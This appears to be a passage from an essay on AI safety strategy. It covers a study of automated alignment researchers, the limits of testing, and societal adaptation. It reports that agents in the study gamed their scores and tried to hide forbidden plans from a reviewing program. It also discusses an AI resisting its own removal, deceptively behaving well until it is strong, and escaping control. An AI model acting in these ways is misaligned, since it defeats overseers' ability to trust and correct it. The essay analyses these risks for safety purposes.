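The best evidence for this view is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which tested whether AI systems could do some of the research themselves. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small model.

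Each copy read a survey of earlier research, wrote down its proposed method before seeing any results, trained the small model for about half an hour, and received a score. It then posted the result for the other copies to build on. Chen and colleagues barred the copies from using answers from stronger models or questions from the tests, and rejected methods that clearly made the small model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

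Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five public tests using the geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests but only 5% on a third would score about 32%, compared with 55% under an ordinary average. A method that brought no improvement on one of the tests scored zero.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. They also improved results on a test the copies had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

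Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to propose ideas, for up to eight hours' work each. On deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for the best of Claude's roughly 150 attempts. This overstates the difference, since Claude's best method did only about 20% better than the best human one. The human researchers also had no chance to test and revise their ideas.

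In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. It used about 2,400 examples, whereas Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for an earlier chatbot, Llama 2-Chat. But the 65% was measured with the same auditing tool Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on, and the early version had already received some safety training. The result is promising, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace the rest of Anthropic's process.

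Narrow safety work of this kind has become cheaper. Running one of the automated researchers cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier study in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reported that the agents did better than human researchers.

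The August results don't support leaving everything until late, though. The automated researchers relied on tests and methods that people had already developed. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals built on one published technique, and on power seeking, 95% trained the model on preferences, mostly with a simpler method derived from the 2017 one. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 21% of the sycophancy gap instead of 29%, although the comparison used only one run of each kind.

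Giving an automated researcher a starting idea from a human expert made no difference across 30 runs. This suggests that early researchers do more lasting good by building tests and publishing what they learn than by guessing at the final solution. If everyone had followed Hanson's advice to wait, the later work would have been harder.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

Chen and colleagues limited their claim to failures that people can already measure. They point out that some dangerous behaviour may be too rare or too new to have a test, or may appear only during tasks that last days. They also didn't check whether their improvements survive heavy further training on other tasks.

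Another limit is that the automated researchers sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a test or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. Chen and colleagues caught the cheating partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, so a system that hid its reasoning could have cheated more without raising the count.

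These limits matter most for dangers that people can't learn from afterwards. Todd calls losing control of a powerful AI system "a mistake that can only be made once". Yudkowsky made this worry more precise in the 2013 conversation. He trusted statistics for repeated draws from the same barrel, but thought 10,000 successful tests in a simulation would reveal much less about the first use in the real world. A superintelligent system's first real decision would come from a different barrel, because the system would have options that no earlier one had.

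Testing has limits even if a system meets the same kinds of situations in use as it did in testing. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system used a million times would fail about 300 times. A company can tolerate 300 flattering answers and correct the problem in the next version, but it could not tolerate one failure that ended human control.

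Whether later work will be good enough therefore depends on how closely the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. Shah and other optimists expect warning signs that researchers will take seriously. According to Shah, MIRI expects trial and error to produce only solutions that appear to work. Encouragingly, Claude's methods still worked on larger models, but even those models had no realistic way to seize power. The experiment can't show how a system would behave if it had good reason to act well only until it was strong enough to stop doing so.

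The one-attempt argument also doesn't imply that people should do all the work as early as possible. They need a good method before the first dangerous system exists, but the best research may still come in the last few years before then, on systems that resemble it. Waiting is risky because that final stage could last only months. Todd recommends speeding up safety research now because AI may soon accelerate its own development. If the final stage lasted six months, there wouldn't be enough time to solve a safety problem that required two years of sequential steps, unless AI could speed up those steps too.

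### Adapting society instead

A broader approach is to prepare society for whatever AI systems appear. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities people develop or how these spread. They compare it to building sea walls in addition to cutting carbon emissions.

They think it will become more important because AI systems get cheaper to copy. Training GPT-3, a language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed it could match the model for a tenth of that. Lower costs let more developers build such systems, and a government might be able to supervise five developers but not five thousand.

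Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into steps and look for ways to intervene in the later ones. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

Suppose criminals use AI to make 100 attempts a year to attack hospital computers, 10% succeed, and each success closes a hospital for ten days. These invented figures give 100 days of closure a year. Better policing across borders deters a fifth of the attempts, leaving 80. Software that finds and repairs weaknesses halves the success rate to 5%, and backup systems shorten each closure to four days. Together, the three measures reduce closures to 16 days a year (80 × 0.05 × 4), an 84% cut, while the most effective measure alone would cut them by 60%.

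Governments have already tried part of this. Bernardi and colleagues mention a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, for AI systems that find and fix flaws in important software. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. In 2026, Todd reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found a flaw that had survived 27 years of human review. Defenders benefit from such tools only if they repair the flaws before attackers find them with similar tools.

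Many forms of adaptation are also broad measures, but the two ideas are different. Backup power for a hospital is both, since it also helps in a storm. Software that detects AI-generated video is adaptation too, but it is narrow because it would be nearly worthless if nobody made such videos. Keeping the peace between great powers is broad, but if it makes AI safer by slowing an arms race, it works by changing what people build, so it isn't adaptation. A planner who wants protection against an unknown threat should therefore check what else a measure is good for, even if it counts as adaptation.

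The most serious objection is that adaptation may fail against loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues include this danger among their examples, mainly as a gradual process in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI until nobody can oversee them. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes roles, requiring human approval, and removing AI systems that make harmful decisions.

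Those steps could work while people still have the power to take them. The last one would fail against a system that could prevent its own removal. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harm could become permanent if it goes uninterrupted even briefly. As one defence, they suggest investing heavily in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people wish where people can't supervise them. Adaptation to this threat therefore still depends partly on narrow work.

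A few adaptive measures might help even after a system had escaped. Todd notes that nobody can currently find all the computers such a system might be using or switch them off quickly, but that engineers could design chips to make this possible. The chips would have to be in place years beforehand, and the measure would be almost as narrow as the research it was meant to back up.

If adaptation does nothing against the worst threat, the choice resembles the last row of the earlier break-even table, where the narrow measure needed only about a 3% chance of fitting the threat to break even. If people lose control of AI slowly enough to notice and reverse it, adaptation could prevent much of the harm, and the narrow measure would need a much higher chance to be worth more.
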